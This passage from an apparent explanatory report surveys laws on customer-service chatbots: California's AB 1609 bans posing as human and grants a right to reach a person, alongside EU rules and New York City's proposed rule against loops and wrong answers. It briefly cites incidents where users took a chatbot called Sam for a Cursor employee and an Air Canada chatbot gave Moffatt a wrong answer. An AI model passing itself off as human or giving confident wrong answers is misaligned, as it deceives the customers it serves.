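That law does not cover bots used only for customer service, but a second California law will from 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the official text, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September. The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may not present a customer service chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is artificial if it is likely to mislead a reasonable person. The law defines such a chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", so this part of the law does not cover a plain telephone menu.

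Among the incidents above, disclosing that the chatbot was a program would have made the clearest difference at Cursor, where users thought Sam was an employee. Moffatt, Maxwell and the Oxford participants all knew they were using a program. The experiments on trust suggest that labelling a chatbot does little to help people spot a wrong answer.

### Duties to provide a person

The other half of AB 1609 deals with failure to complete a task. A customer must be able to ask for a human agent during business hours through a commonly understood command or menu choice. The business must then make a good faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep the total waiting time under an hour. This duty covers every channel the business uses for customer service, including old telephone menus as well as LLMs.

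Legislators weakened the requirement as the bill progressed. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) describes an early version that required access to a person within five minutes and a procedure for complaints about being unable to reach one, but the final law has neither. Only public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. It exempts hospitals' communications about care, appointments and bills, and its definition of services excludes those with a free option. Cursor has a free plan, so a future chatbot like Sam might not be covered.

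Support for the law was broad. The bill's author, Rick Chavez Zbur, said it was probably his most popular of the session, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) that bots answer routine questions quickly and cheaply at any hour, but warned of "chatbot purgatory" for people with urgent problems. The California Senate Judiciary Committee was blunter about generative chatbots, writing in its own *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) that "everybody hates them".

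*Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,001 American adults, which suggests that people object more to bots' failures than to automation itself. The most common top complaint about customer service was a bot that doesn't understand the customer (25.9%), ahead of long hold times (22.8%). But 85% said they would be likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Parloa, which commissioned the survey, sells AI agents for customer service and so had an interest in that last result.

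Narrower rights to reach a person already exist. California's AB 578 gives customers of food delivery platforms access to a human when automation can't resolve a problem (Morehouse, 2026, *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*). Since 19 June 2026, rules under EU Directive 2023/2673 have entitled consumers buying financial services at a distance to ask for a person before they sign a contract, if the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. This right would help someone choosing a loan more than someone disputing a charge, because it applies after signing only in justified cases.

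Unlike California's law, New York City's proposal also covers bad answers. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published it on 20 October 2026. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that it would apply to any company doing business in the city whose service system uses technology for all or "substantially all" of the communication. Businesses would have to disclose the automation at the start. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* confirms that this applies to telephone menus, so a program would have to be labelled even if nobody would mistake it for a person.

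A business would also break the rule by promising help and then repeatedly and unreasonably sending customers to irrelevant menus or giving them wrong information. If it gave customers no way to reach a person, the city would presume a violation, and the business would have to prove otherwise. Brinsa explains that reaching a person should take a single step, such as pressing 0, and that customers should get an estimated wait. When nobody is available, the business could offer an alternative such as a callback.

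Companies would have to count, at least once a year, how many automated conversations solved the problem without a transfer and how many came from customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count would include some of the failures that containment misses, though not the customers who gave up for good. Fines would start at $525 and rise to $3,500 from the third violation, and businesses would owe restitution to the customers they harmed.

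The rule is not yet in force. The city held a hearing on 19 November, and the comment period closes in December, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026). The city is already using its existing powers to sue CarGurus, a car-shopping website, for allegedly deceiving consumers with an AI chatbot, among other things.

| Duty | Status in early December 2026 | Problem it addresses |
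|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50: disclose the AI system | in force | imitation |
| California companion chatbot law: disclose, and remind minors | in force | imitation |
| EU Directive 2023/2673: a person on request in financial services | in force | failure to help |
| California AB 578: a person for food delivery problems | in force | failure to help |
| California AB 1609: no posing as human | from 1 January 2027 | imitation |
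| California AB 1609: a person on request | from 1 January 2027 | failure to help |
| New York City: disclose automation at the start | proposed | imitation |
| New York City: a route to a person, no loops or erroneous answers | proposed | failure to help |

A right to speak to a person works best when customers can see that the program has failed, as they can when a bank's chatbot keeps them in a loop. Moffatt had no reason to ask for a person, because the chatbot's answer looked complete. New York's proposal comes closest to covering his situation. Under it, relying on technology would be no defence to any violation of the laws the department enforces, which is much the same as what the tribunal told Air Canada.
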